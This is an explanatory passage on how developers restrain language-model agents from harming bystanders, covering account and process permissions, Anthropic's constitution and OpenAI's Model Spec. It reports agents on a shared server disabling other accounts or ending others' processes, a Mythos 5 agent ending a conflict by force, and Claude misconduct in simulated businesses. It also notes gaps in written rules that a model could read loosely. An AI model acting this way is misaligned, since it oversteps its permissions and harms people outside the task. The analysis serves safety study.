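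For language-model agents, the equivalent of removing the freeze action is withholding permission to disable other accounts or end other people's processes. This would have blocked some of the methods that agents used on Anthropic's shared server. The drawback is similar, because an agent without these permissions can't stop a runaway process that is slowing everyone down. General tools are also harder to restrict than a gridworld action, since an agent that can send requests may be able to overload a service without any special permission.

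### What developers tell their models about other people

Developers also write rules in ordinary language. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 distinguishes the people Claude acts for, its principals, from everyone else, whose wellbeing Claude should still care about. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. The constitution also tells Claude to consider how severe and reversible a possible harm is and whether the people affected have consented. A single short freeze would lack consent but be mild and reversible, so a model that judged each freeze separately might allow too many.

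Under the late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model acting on someone's behalf should stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects. The Model Spec describes side effects mainly as ones the user or developer might not want, so this rule gives weak protection to a bystander whose loss helps the user. Other rules in the Model Spec restrict helping to harm people, but a model may not classify a cancelled booking or a disabled account as that sort of harm.

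Little direct evidence shows whether such rules hold when breaking them would help the user. Mythos 5 came out months after the constitution, yet in some runs on Anthropic's shared server, one of its agents still ended the conflict by force before agreeing to a truce, so the rules evidently don't guarantee restraint. They may have contributed to the truces, but nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them. The evidence for changing a model's training is somewhat better, since Claude's misconduct in the simulated businesses disappeared after Anthropic did this.
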